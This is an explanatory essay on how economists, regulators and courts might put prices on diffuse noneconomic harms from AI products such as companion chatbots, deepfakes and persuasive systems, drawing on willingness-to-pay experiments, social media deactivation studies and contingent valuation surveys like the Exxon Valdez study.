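# Valuing Diffuse Noneconomic Harms in Decisions About Deploying AI Systems

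## Harms without a price and the decisions that need one

A noneconomic harm is a loss that has no market price, such as pain, distress, humiliation, loss of trust or damage to a relationship. Courts have long had to turn such losses into sums of money, and governments face a similar task when they weigh the costs and benefits of a new rule. AI systems make the problem larger, because one product can do a little harm to each of many millions of people. Whoever decides whether to release or withdraw that product can look up its revenue and running costs, but not the price of a user's loneliness. To estimate such a price, economists, officials and courts can observe what people pay to avoid a harm, ask people what they would pay, measure lost health or life satisfaction, or use the damages that juries award or statutes set.

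California law already draws a usable line between the two kinds of loss. Section 1431.2 of the civil code, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defines economic damages as "objectively verifiable monetary losses", including medical bills and lost earnings. The same section, as quoted by the California Supreme Court in *Rashidi v. Moser*, defines noneconomic damages as "subjective, non-monetary losses", including emotional distress, humiliation and the loss of someone's companionship. "Subjective" here means that no receipt can confirm the amount, though the loss may still be real. One event can easily cause both kinds of loss. Someone who becomes depressed suffers a noneconomic loss, and also an economic one if they have to pay for treatment.

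A diffuse harm is spread over many people, and is often small for each of them and hard to trace to one cause. *Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022) describes two ways in which small harms add up. Many organisations can each harm the same person slightly, as when hundreds of unwanted emails, each a minor inconvenience, together become a real imposition. Or one organisation can slightly harm each of several million people. Judges tend to consider only the single plaintiff and so see almost no harm. But the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, accepts in its policy on unfair practices that "a small harm to a large number of people" may be substantial.

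### Price, size and cause

These harms have three distinct features that are easy to confuse: they have no market price, they are small for each person, and their cause is unclear. Each feature sometimes occurs without the others, but they often occur together. Solove and Citron's *Risk and Anxiety* (2018), for example, calls the harm from leaked personal data "intangible, risk-oriented, and diffuse."

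When a website publishes a sex video without the subject's consent, the humiliation has no price, but it is large, it falls on one person, and everyone knows who published the video. US courts let that person recover money for distress alone, as Solove and Citron point out, while they routinely dismiss claims for anxiety over a leaked Social Security number. Neither kind of distress has a market price, so the lack of one cannot explain why courts dismiss the second claim. By contrast, an app that overcharges every customer by 50p spreads tiny losses across many people, but anyone can state the amount exactly and identify who caused it. A victim of identity theft may lose a large and exactly known sum without ever learning which of several leaks exposed the data.

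The three problems need different solutions. A missing price requires a method of valuation. Smallness does not affect the price, but it leaves no one with a reason to complain, sue or keep records. An unclear cause requires more evidence, because asking people what they would pay to avoid loneliness cannot establish whether a chatbot made anyone lonely.

### Three test cases

Companion chatbots are programs that act as a friend, partner or confidant. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, describes them as products that companies engineer to hold attention through personalised content and simulated empathy. The worry is that they crowd out human relationships and deepen loneliness, even for users who found them helpful at first. Lawsuits allege much worse, including that chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides. Those are grave harms to identifiable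 people, whereas the diffuse harm is to the far larger number who merely see their friends less. The diffuse harm is hard to establish, since many things affect a person's mental health and the company often holds the only records of use. An appendix of AI harms and benefits by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, lists addiction as a harm and companionship, for people who have no human company available, as a benefit. The same hour of conversation could count as either. A user's willingness to subscribe does not settle which it is. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK Treasury's manual for weighing public decisions, warns that a product may be worse for its buyers' wellbeing than they realise, in which case its market price is too low.

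Deepfakes are images, recordings or videos in which AI shows a real person doing or saying something that never happened. The person in a sexual deepfake neither made the picture nor used the software. Economists call the harm to that person an externality, which is a harm or benefit to people who took no part in a transaction. Pollution is the standard example. The price a customer pays for an image generator includes nothing for the person in the picture, so people make more such pictures than they would if it did. The harm to that person can be severe, and it is the least diffuse of the harms considered here. A second harm is very diffuse, because everyone who relies on recordings bears a little of it. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a liar can more easily dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an effect that Curl and Rozenshtein discuss under its usual name, the "liar's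 dividend".

Persuasive systems are AI systems that change what people believe or do, whether or not their designers intended it. The harm they cause is hard to value, first because its victims are hard to identify. Someone whom a chatbot has talked into a false belief may feel no distress and may even be grateful for the conversation. Part of the harm also falls on things that nobody owns. Under manipulation, SCSP lists the damage that highly personalised content can do to an informed citizenry and to trust in the structures of society. Shared trust resembles what economists call a public good. Nobody can stop others from benefiting from it, and one person's reliance on it leaves no less for anyone else, so there is no way to charge for it and no price to observe. Some specialists doubt that anyone can assess this damage with present tools. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues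 (2025) argue that safety engineers, who have traditionally counted physical harm, should now count psychological harm too. They would leave out systemic harm, meaning broad damage to communities and institutions, because existing methods for identifying and evaluating risks cannot handle it. They assign it to the wider field of ethical AI, which may be sensible for engineers but leaves others to assess the harm.

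### The sum

All the valuation methods feed one calculation:

*net benefit = benefits − (people exposed × chance of harm × size of harm × duration × price per unit) − other costs*

Officials use a fuller version of this calculation. Under the UK government's manual, analysts add up a proposal's benefits and costs to society over its life, remove general inflation, give less weight to later effects, and subtract the total costs from the total benefits. A noneconomic harm enters the calculation as one of the costs.

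The first four terms in the bracket are facts to be estimated. "People exposed" is a head count, which for deepfakes has to include people who may never have heard of the product. "Chance of harm" means the extra chance that the system adds. Some of a chatbot's users would have grown lonelier anyway, so the analyst has to compare what happened to users with what would have happened without the chatbot. Size is how much worse off each affected person is, on some scale, and duration is how long that lasts.

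Suppose, with invented figures, that a companion chatbot has 10 million users, that it lowers the life satisfaction of 2% of them by one point on a scale from 0 to 10, and that the effect lasts six months. Then

*10,000,000 × 0.02 × 1 × 0.5 = 100,000*

so the product costs its users 100,000 point-years of life satisfaction. Every number so far has a right answer, even if nobody knows it. The price does not. At £1,000 per point-year the harm comes to £100 million, and at £10,000 it comes to £1 billion, and no further study of the chatbot's users would show which of the two is correct. The price is a value that someone has to choose.

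Evidence about what people give up to avoid a harm can inform that choice but cannot settle it. Someone still has to decide, for instance, whether a pound lost by a poor household counts the same as a pound lost by a rich one. The UK government lets its analysts give more weight to the poor household's loss. The weight is the ratio of the national median income to the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3, so a group with half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.5. Analysts must show the weighted and unweighted results side by side.

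Fact and value are a little harder to separate than the formula suggests. Measuring a harm's size in points of life satisfaction already involves a judgment about what counts, and a humiliation or a loss of trust in the news may barely change the score. The benefits also need prices. Because the terms multiply, an error in any of them changes the total by the same factor, so overstating the chance of harm tenfold distorts the total as much as setting the price ten times too high. For companion chatbots, the estimate of that chance may well be less reliable than the price.

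The formula also shows how a harm can be large without being large for anyone. Let a product cause each of its 100 million users distress worth £2:

*100,000,000 × £2 = £200,000,000*

The £2 here already combines size, duration and price, and the chance of harm is one. No user would sue over £2 because, as Citron and Solove observe of small privacy harms, a lawsuit is not worth the time or money to any one person. The £200 million total leaves out the product's benefits. If the same users each gain £3 worth of enjoyment, the benefits exceed the harm by £100 million before other costs. The total also doesn't show how the harm is distributed, since one million users who each suffer £200 worth of distress would produce the same figure.

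Richard Lloyd, with money from a commercial litigation funder, tried to sue Google on behalf of some 4 million iPhone users in England and Wales, alleging that it had secretly tracked their browsing for several months in 2011 and 2012. The suggested damages were £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court unanimously refused to let the claim go ahead. It held that the statute compensated people for financial loss or distress, and Lloyd had not tried to prove either for any individual, doubtless because person-by-person proof would have made the case uneconomic. The £3 billion came from multiplying the number of users by a loss nobody had measured, so we can learn little from it about how much the tracking hurt them.

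### Who decides, and what a missing term does

A deployment decision is a choice to release, change, restrict or withdraw an AI system. The developer usually decides first, and a regulator or court can then impose a different decision. "Developer" can cover several companies, since a firm may build a companion app on another firm's model and sell it through a third firm's platform. Curl and Rozenshtein count seven kinds of actor that a law might target, from chip designers to end users. A regulator can demand tests before release, but people can seek compensation in court only after they have been harmed.

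These decision-makers count different costs and benefits. A company's accounts include its revenue, its computing bills and whatever it expects to pay in fines and settlements. They leave out £2 worth of distress that nobody will sue over, however many times it occurs. Solove and Citron blame this gap for the growing number of data breaches, because the companies that hold the data do not bear the costs to the people whose data leaks.

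Regulators are supposed to count those costs. US agencies have used benefit-cost analysis since the Reagan administration, but they often leave parts of it blank. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) reports that of 30 major US rules the White House budget office reviewed in fiscal year 2023, 36.7% came without figures for either costs or benefits. The article also cites a study of education rules in which 71% of the analyses put a dollar value on costs and 4% put one on benefits. One would expect roughly this gap, because invoices record what it costs to comply with a rule but not the harm the rule prevents.

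Leaving a harm out of a sum gives the same answer as setting it to zero, so analysts who omit users' distress because they cannot price it are valuing it at zero, whatever they believe about its importance. *Draft Circular A-4* (2023), from the White House budget office (OMB), warned that when some important effects have no money value, the option with the greatest monetised net benefit may not be the best one for society. The government adopted the revised guidance in November 2023 and rescinded it in January 2025 (Robinson 2025, *Guidance Is Not Enough*), but the arithmetic is the same under any guidance. Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* describes an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose analysis of a loosened rule reported small costs and savings for businesses but put no figures on the health benefits that the public would forgo.

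An analyst can instead describe the unpriced harm in words beside the total. The UK government asks for this, and under its manual a proposal whose priced benefits fall short of its costs may still be worth doing. The harm is then no longer counted as zero, but its weight depends on who reads the description. Officials can treat such an effect as insignificant or decisive, as The Regulatory Review notes, and outsiders have no clear way to tell which they did or why. Scores have a similar weakness. SCSP has regulators rate each kind of harm from 1 to 5 and choose their own weights, but a 4 for emotional injury cannot be subtracted from a revenue figure in pounds.

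The best argument for pricing these harms is that every decision to release or withdraw a system already implies a price for them, and other people can challenge that price if the decision-maker has to state it. The best argument against it is that anyone who sets a price assumes it is acceptable for a large enough gain to some people to offset the humiliation of others who never agreed to the exchange.

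## Willingness to pay measured from real choices

Economists usually prefer observing people's choices to asking for their opinions, because choosing means giving something up. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to gain a benefit or avoid a harm, and people reveal something about it whenever they accept or refuse a trade between money and something else they care about. Bar-Gill's *Willingness to Pay* explains that officials want this figure as a proxy because nobody can directly observe how much better or worse off a policy makes someone.

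The best-known example comes from wages. Suppose, with invented figures, that roofers face an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of dying each year and earn $1,000 a year more than similar workers in safer jobs. Among 10,000 roofers, about one more dies each year, and together they receive an extra $10 million for bearing the risk. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life, and US agencies routinely use such figures to judge safety rules. Bar-Gill points out that a wage reflects the marginal worker, who would leave if the pay were slightly lower, and that this worker may be poorer than average. The method also assumes that roofers know how dangerous roofing is.

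In principle, the same approach could put a price on distress, for example by measuring the extra pay of people who screen violent images for an AI company. But there is no labour market for loneliness or lost trust, so researchers who want to observe real choices about these harms have to set up the choices themselves.

### A bid that it pays to make honestly

Someone who has to pay whatever they bid has a reason to bid low. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak removed that reason in 1964 by separating the bid from the price. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, used their procedure to find out how much 577 US adults valued an AI tool that draws diagrams. It works like this:

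1. The participant receives some money and enters the most they would pay for one attempt with the tool. A successful attempt earns $0.50.
2. A computer draws a price at random.
3. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant pays the price (not the bid) and uses the tool.
4. If the bid is lower than the price, the participant pays nothing and doesn't use the tool.

Bidders can never do better than to bid exactly what an attempt is worth to them, and any other bid sometimes does worse. Suppose an attempt is worth $0.25 to someone. If they bid $0.35, they pay more than it is worth to them whenever the price lands between $0.25 and $0.35. If they bid $0.15, they miss a chance to buy it for less than it is worth to them whenever the price lands between $0.15 and $0.25. At any other price, the result is the same as if they had bid $0.25.

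The mathematics also shows a weakness. Let *v* be the true value and *b* the bid, and let the price be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to *M*. The bidder's average gain is

*(vb − b²/2) / M*

which is largest when *b = v*. A bid that misses the true value by an amount *e* costs the bidder *e²/2M* on average. With prices running up to $200, someone who is wrong by $20 loses an average of $1. The procedure takes away the reason to lie, but it gives people little reason to think hard about the last few dollars.

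Anthis and colleagues found that bids responded to quality. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, then bid an average of $0.27 if they had seen one error, $0.24 if they had seen three and $0.21 if they had seen five. At those error rates, a $0.50 reward is worth an average of $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, so bids fell as errors increased, but by much less than the expected reward did. However, participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted that they would do as well as the demonstration.

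### Buying prices and selling prices

Willingness to accept (WTA) is the lowest payment a person would take for giving up a benefit or bearing a harm. Researchers measure it by running the procedure in reverse. The participant names the lowest payment they would take, and the computer draws an offer. If the offer is at least that much, the participant gives the thing up and receives the amount offered.

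WTA is often much higher than WTP for the same thing. One reason is that people's wealth limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. Another is that people tend to mind losing something more than they value gaining it. Reviewing earlier privacy research in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) note that people often demand a lot of money to reveal a sensitive fact but won't pay even a modest sum to protect it.

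Choosing between willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) means taking a position on who has which rights. Asking people what they would pay to avoid humiliation assumes they have no existing right to be free of it, whereas asking what payment they would accept to endure it assumes they do. Bar-Gill suggests that WTA may be the better measure when a policy removes an existing entitlement, and expects it to depend less on wealth. WTA seems clearly the right measure for a person depicted in a sexual deepfake, but some people would answer that no sum is enough, and an analyst can't include that answer in a total.

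### Paying people to leave social media

Many chatbots and most social media are free, so they have no price to indicate how much users value them. Researchers can still estimate that value by offering users money to stop using them. The best evidence so far comes from social media.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment that became a model for later studies. Participants deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The median valuation of Facebook was $100. People who deactivated it spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone, knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher wellbeing. Afterwards, they valued Facebook less and used it much less. Allcott and colleagues concluded that the usual measures may overstate what users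 gain.

Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) reported two much larger experiments from the weeks before the 2020 election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers worked in partnership with Meta, which owns both platforms (Business Today, 2026). People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first of those weeks. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, either effect would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. An analysis the researchers call exploratory suggests that people over 35 account for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect.

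People want $100 to give up Facebook even though going without it makes them slightly happier. They may value news and contact for reasons that have little to do with mood, or they may misjudge how Facebook affects them. Even if they make no mistake, they may want the money because leaving while everyone else stays is quite different from everyone leaving together.

### The price when everyone quits

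Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility for TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. In the summer of 2023, they asked US college students to put a value on four weeks without one of the platforms, under three conditions.

The researchers first asked what payment each student would need to quit the platform while every other student kept using it. They used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, broken into a series of yes-or-no offers that narrowed each student's price to a range of $20. Next they asked what payment a student would need if the researchers had also asked all other participating students at the university to quit for money. Last, each student chose between deactivating the accounts of all participants at the university, including their own, and deactivating none. Students who preferred deactivation were then asked whether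 they would still prefer it if they would be paid to keep the platform. Turning down $60, for example, showed a willingness to pay at least that much for the deactivation. The researchers promised to pay the other students just enough to make up for their loss, so that nobody had to worry about harming classmates.

| Average value of four weeks, and shares of users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
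| Payment a user needs to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user needs when the others have been asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount a user would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Amount a non-user would pay for everyone to quit | $65 | $39 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |
| Users who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

The average TikTok user therefore wants $55 to leave TikTok and would give up $24 to have it gone. Bursztyn and colleagues explain the switch by what each question compares:

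*price to quit alone = life as a user − life as the only one who quit*

*value of the product = life as a user − life without the product*

If a world without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, the current world is worth −$24. For that user to demand $55 before quitting, being the only one who quit must be worth −$79, since −24 − (−79) = 55. The $55 measures how unpleasant it is to be left out, and TikTok itself creates that unpleasantness. On a campus with 1,000 such users, adding up the amounts they would demand to quit alone gives an apparent benefit of $55,000 over four weeks, but the users are $24,000 worse off than if TikTok did not exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, and it can occur even if no user is addicted or confused.

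A regulator who withdraws a product withdraws it for everyone, so the regulator needs to know the product's value rather than the price at which one person would quit while others stay. Subscription fees, and studies that pay people to leave one at a time, can reveal only that price. A company can raise it by making life worse for non-users. In the policy brief *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) mention that TikTok hides comments from people without accounts and that X blocks them from seeing full threads.

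Two checks support the explanation. Among users who wanted a platform gone, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok mentioned a fear of missing out when they explained why they stayed. The researchers also ran the experiment on navigation apps, which hardly anyone uses to keep up with friends. Students put a positive value on those apps even when everyone would lose them, and only 5% preferred a world without them. If dislike of technology companies or the wording of the questions had caused the negative values for social media, the value of navigation apps would probably have been negative too.

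The result for Instagram is much weaker than the one for TikTok. Fewer than half of Instagram's users would pay for everyone to quit, and the median user values its existence at $10, so the average is negative only because a minority feels strongly. Yet in the survey, Instagram's users were more likely than TikTok's to prefer a world without their platform. Bursztyn and colleagues treat the survey answers as support for their prices, because students who preferred a world without a platform also tended to be willing to pay for everyone to quit it. But it is hard to see why 60% of TikTok's users would pay for a campus without it while only 33% would prefer a world without it. Perhaps many of them wanted only a month's break.

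The sample also has problems. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and the Instagram users who declined were less likely than those who took part to prefer a world without the platform (39% against 57%). With non-users included, the average participant would pay $43 to be rid of TikTok. But non-users made up nearly half of that final sample and only a third of the students who started the survey. Restoring the original proportions lowers the figure to about $38, still well above the $24 for users alone.

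The mass blackout never happened either, because it required recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university and the researchers did not manage this anywhere. They concede that their instructions came close to deception. Participants in the Instagram and maps experiments put the chance of recruiting enough students at about 45%, so their answers fall somewhere between real choices and survey responses.

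Even with perfect data, users would find it hard to escape this kind of trap by agreement. They still wanted to be paid $39 or $37 to quit when the others had been asked to quit too, so each would be tempted to go back once the others had left. Some of the researchers have since founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media.

### Betrayal that barely shows in the choices

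Erlei and colleagues tried to isolate the non-monetary part of a privacy harm. Their 610 online participants chose between a standard basket of goods worth 20 coins and a basket worth 35 coins that an AI system had personalised (50 coins were worth $1). Choosing the AI brought a risk of losing 30 coins later. For two-thirds of participants, the risk came from a data leak, after which a seller's algorithm would use their information to charge them more. This information was either demographic (gender, age and income range) or a record of their preferences, such as their attitude to risk. The rest faced a random surcharge of the same size with no leak, so any difference in behaviour had to come from something other than the money at stake. Half of all participants knew that the chance of loss was 30%, and the other half knew only that it was between 10% and 50%.

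When people knew the chance of a leak or surcharge, about half chose the AI in either case. The AI basket was worth 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins on average, 6 more than the standard one. A dislike of leaks worth 12 cents would have been enough to change the choice of someone who otherwise cared only about average winnings, yet leaks put off no more people than surcharges did. When the chance was vague, 56% of people facing a surcharge chose the AI, compared with 42% of those whose preferences might leak and 34% of those whose demographic details might.

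The participants' reported feelings did not match their choices. Afterwards they rated betrayal, violated trust and the sense of having made a mistake on five-point scales. The average across the three was about 2.8 for a surcharge and roughly a point higher for a leak, and knowing the exact odds made almost no difference. So the people who knew the odds would feel more betrayed by a leak than by a surcharge, but they were no less willing to risk a leak. Either the feeling is real but worth only a few cents to them, or they did not think of it when they chose, and anyone trying to price betrayal from choices would need to know which.

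The researchers also used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure to sell a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. People who had used the AI bid an average of 17.7 coins and the others bid 13.6, although the label could not earn anybody more than 15. Erlei and colleagues interpret the overbidding as strong demand for certainty about privacy. That seems doubtful, because people facing a surcharge lottery, with no privacy at stake, bid about as much to avoid it. Bids could only range from 0 to 30 coins, so careless bidding would also average about 15.

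A later change in the bids is more informative. Participants who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 to 4 coins (6 or 7 cents), while those who learned that they had drawn the surcharge barely changed theirs. This increase may be the experiment's closest estimate of a price for feeling betrayed.

Erlei and colleagues also report a "willingness to accept", but they use the term for the highest price a participant would accept from the seller's algorithm in a bargaining game, not for compensation for a harm. The threat of a leak had no clear effect on this price.

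### Benefits are easier to price

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most that buyers would pay for something and what they actually pay. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that Americans had gained about $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. They based this estimate on users' choices between keeping the tools and accepting a payment to go without them for a month. On average, users wanted about $98 to give up the tools for that long.

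Researchers can estimate what a chatbot is worth to a user by paying that user to give it up. They cannot run a matching experiment for most of the harms; for example, they cannot sell one citizen a month in which recordings are trustworthy again. A cost-benefit total that includes only the effects with reliable prices will therefore tend to favour release.

The $97 billion also has the same weakness as the $55 for TikTok, because it comes from people who imagine giving up the tools while everyone else keeps them. If some people use AI mainly because their colleagues or classmates do, part of that total reflects the value they place on not falling behind.

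### What the buyer knows, and what the buyer has

A choice shows what something is worth to a person only if the person understands it. Facebook's users valued it less after a month away, which suggests that at least some of them had not understood what they were valuing. AI products raise a further worry, because a user may keep wanting a chatbot they no longer enjoy. An AI system can also create some of the wants it then satisfies, as Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*.

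A bigger gap is that the standard measure assigns a value of zero, by definition, to people who never buy the product. Yet Bursztyn and colleagues found that students who did not use TikTok would have paid more than its users to see it gone. They could measure this only because they also asked non-users. For deepfakes, a study of customers would miss nearly all of the harm.

The oldest complaint about WTP is that it rises with wealth. Bar-Gill uses US data to compare a person at the 70th percentile of wealth with one at the 30th, and the richer person has 14.7 times as much. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth, one of the forms Bar-Gill works with, each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of wellbeing, and WTP for a given small improvement is proportional to wealth. The richer person will then pay 14.7 times as much for the same relief from distress. A small improvement could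 therefore do the poorer person 14 times as much good as another does the richer person and still have a lower WTP. The US Department of Transportation has accepted a version of this result. It values an hour saved on a plane or high-speed train above an hour saved on a bus, explicitly because the passengers are richer.

Officials can avoid this by using the population's average WTP for everybody, as they do with the value of a statistical life. Bar-Gill shows that whether a uniform figure helps depends on who pays. If taxpayers fund the measure, as with better schools, a uniform figure is the better guide to wellbeing and tends to narrow the gap between rich and poor. If the people who benefit also pay, as when a safety rule raises the price of cars, it can make poor buyers pay for protection when they would rather keep the money. A rule requiring safeguards on a subscription chatbot seems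 closer to the car safety rule, at least if the company passes the cost on to subscribers.

Another reply is to keep the individual bids and weight them by income. Suppose people with half the median income would each pay £10 to avoid some harm, and people with twice the median would each pay £30. With an exponent of 1.3, the UK government's formula gives the two groups weights of about 2.46 and 0.41. The weighted bids are roughly £25 and £12, so the poorer group's harm counts for more.

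This answers much of the objection, but choosing the exponent requires a judgment. With an exponent of 0.5, the weighted bids would be about £14 and £21, and the richer group's would still be higher. Bar-Gill's closely related adjustment for wealth assumes that money does equal good to any two people who are equally rich. That is a reasonable rule for a government, though it is certainly false for some pairs of people. Weighting also requires bids that people have actually made. Where no experiment can offer people a real choice, as with trust in recordings, the remaining option is to describe the choice to them and ask what they would pay.

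## Contingent valuation: asking people what avoiding a harm is worth

Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks people what they would pay or accept in a described, hypothetical situation. Its best-known use followed the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 24 March 1989, when the tanker ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound. Economists could estimate the fishermen's losses from the missing catch and the price of fish. But many Americans who had never visited the Sound, and never would, also minded what had happened to it. Economists use the term non-use value (or existence value) for what people would give up to protect something they will never use. *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill*, published in Resources, suggests that this value may have come from a wish to save wild places for future generations or from a sense of stewardship.

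Non-use value can't be inferred from what people buy or where they work. The same is true of part of the harm from AI, since someone who will never appear in a sexual deepfake may still want to live in a country with fewer of them.

### How the Exxon Valdez survey worked

In 1989, a US appeals court held that the public could recover money for lost non-use value after damage to natural resources. Alaska paid for a survey to estimate the non-use value lost in the Exxon Valdez oil spill. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes the questionnaire's 18-month design, which included six focus groups and four pilot surveys of 720 people in total. The final face-to-face interviews lasted about 40 minutes. Interviewers spent almost half of that time explaining what the spill had done, how a proposed programme would prevent another like it, and how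 the respondent's household would pay. They then asked the key question, whether the respondent would vote for the programme if it cost their household a stated amount.

The researchers preferred a vote to an open question because someone who can name any figure can exaggerate to help a cause. With a fixed price, a respondent does best by voting yes if the programme is worth that much to them and no otherwise. This holds only if they believe that their vote might affect the outcome and that the government could make them pay.

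The means of payment also had to be believable. The team considered higher oil prices, but Iraq had just invaded Kuwait and petrol prices were fluctuating, so people might have answered with their petrol bills in mind. They chose a tax instead, which had produced the same or lower values in the pilots. They made it a single payment because people in the focus groups expected to renegotiate any plan lasting more than a few years.

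After the vote, interviewers asked respondents why they had voted that way and what they thought they were voting for, and let them change their votes. They also asked who respondents thought had paid for the survey, to check that the wording did not seem to favour either side. Whenever two designs seemed equally sound, the team chose the one that would give a lower total. For example, they showed no photographs of oiled birds and counted "don't know" as a no.

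### From votes to a value

Each respondent votes on one price, but different respondents get different prices. The analyst then compares the share of yes votes at each. In this example, with invented figures, four similar groups vote on the same programme:

| Tax per household | Share voting yes | Share whose limit is between this price and the next | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 70% | 15% | $1.50 |
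| $25 | 55% | 15% | $3.75 |
| $50 | 40% | 20% | $10.00 |
| $100 | 20% | 20% (this price or more) | $20.00 |
| Total | | 70% | $35.25 |

At $10, 70% vote yes, and at $25 only 55% do. So about 15% of people would pay at least $10 but less than $25. A cautious analyst counts each of them at $10, the least they would pay, and counts the 30% who refuse even $10 at zero. Adding up the groups gives a mean of at least $35.25:

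*lower bound of the mean = sum of (price × share whose limit lies between that price and the next)*

The median is the price at which half the people would vote yes. Support falls from 55% at $25 to 40% at $50, so a straight line between those points puts the median at about $33.

The mean is the right figure for a cost-benefit total, because multiplying it by the number of households gives the whole population's willingness to pay. The median shows what tax would win a majority. The mean also depends heavily on how much people would pay above the highest tax they were asked about, which the survey provides little information on. If the 20% who accept a $100 tax would pay an average of $300 rather than $100, the mean rises from $35.25 to $75.25, while the median doesn't change. Analysts can fit a curve to estimate how much these people would pay, but the estimate then depends on the choice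 of curve.

A survey can narrow the range of what each person might be willing to pay by asking a second question, with a higher price after a yes and a lower one after a no. Carson and colleagues warn that this makes the estimate more precise but biases it downwards, since people no longer have the same reason to answer the second question truthfully.

### A $3 billion estimate and a panel of experts

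*A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992), a report to Alaska's attorney general, estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion, or a little over $30 per household, to avoid another spill like the one from the Exxon Valdez. A separate team of economists valued the lost recreation in Prince William Sound at about $4 million, so almost the whole claim depended on non-use value. Exxon settled before trial, and no court ruled on the figure.

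Exxon also sponsored a conference whose papers attacked the method. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency that had to write the rules for valuing damage from future spills, asked a panel of social scientists to judge the dispute. The Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow led the panel. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993), the panel accepted that WTA is the correct measure for damage that has already happened. But it feared people would give unrealistically high answers if asked what compensation they would need, and regarded WTP as the conservative choice.

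The panel concluded that these surveys can provide "useful information" about non-use value if they follow strict rules. Researchers should test the questionnaire thoroughly, interview a random sample in person, and get a high response rate. They should describe the programme accurately, ask for a yes-or-no vote on it at a stated cost, and prefer designs that avoid overstating its value. They should then check that respondents understood and believed the description, and ask why they voted as they did. Carson and colleagues point out that the Alaskan survey had already followed most of these rules.

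Few surveys about an AI product are likely to meet this standard, at least before release. A developer that plans to launch a chatbot next month has time for an online poll, but not for 18 months of testing whether respondents understand the question.

### Do the answers depend on the size of the harm?

The most damaging evidence against contingent valuation came from an experiment that asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in ponds filled with waste oil. One group read that the measure would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Stating about the same value for a harm regardless of its size is called scope insensitivity. The first group's answer implies that a household would pay 4 cents per bird and the third group's implies less than a twentieth of a cent, so an analyst could get almost any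 price per bird by choosing how many birds to mention.

Arrow and colleagues found it hard to see how someone could pay a substantial sum to save the first 2,000 birds and nothing for the next 198,000, even though people might reasonably care less about each additional bird. They also noticed that the questionnaire described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", so respondents may have thought that all three programmes were too small to differ much. But the wording can't explain every such result. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had already found that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one region.

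In 1992, Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch argued that respondents are buying moral satisfaction, the pleasant feeling of having contributed to a good cause. This feeling may be much the same whether the cause saves one lake or hundreds. In support, they found that causes one group of people rated as more satisfying to contribute to tended to attract more money from another group. If they are right, the $80 reflects a real value that respondents place on giving, but it is a poor measure of how much they value the birds.

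The method's defenders reply that most of this evidence comes from old studies or small experiments, and that well-designed surveys do find higher values for larger harms. The NOAA panel required that people's answers respond to the scale of the damage. This was one of the "burden of proof" requirements that it singled out from its other rules. Carson, Hanemann and colleagues discuss these requirements in *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation*.

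The survey that followed the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico was designed with this test in mind. The team, which included several of the Exxon Valdez researchers, described a smaller set of injuries to some respondents and a larger set to others. Households would pay an average of at least $136 to prevent the smaller set and $153 to prevent the larger one. Multiplying $153 by about 113 million households gave a total of $17.2 billion. The survey passed the scope test, but nobody knows whether the extra $17 was the right amount, because there is no theory of how much more people ought to pay. The 12.5% rise could mean that respondents weighed the extra damage sensibly or that they barely noticed it.

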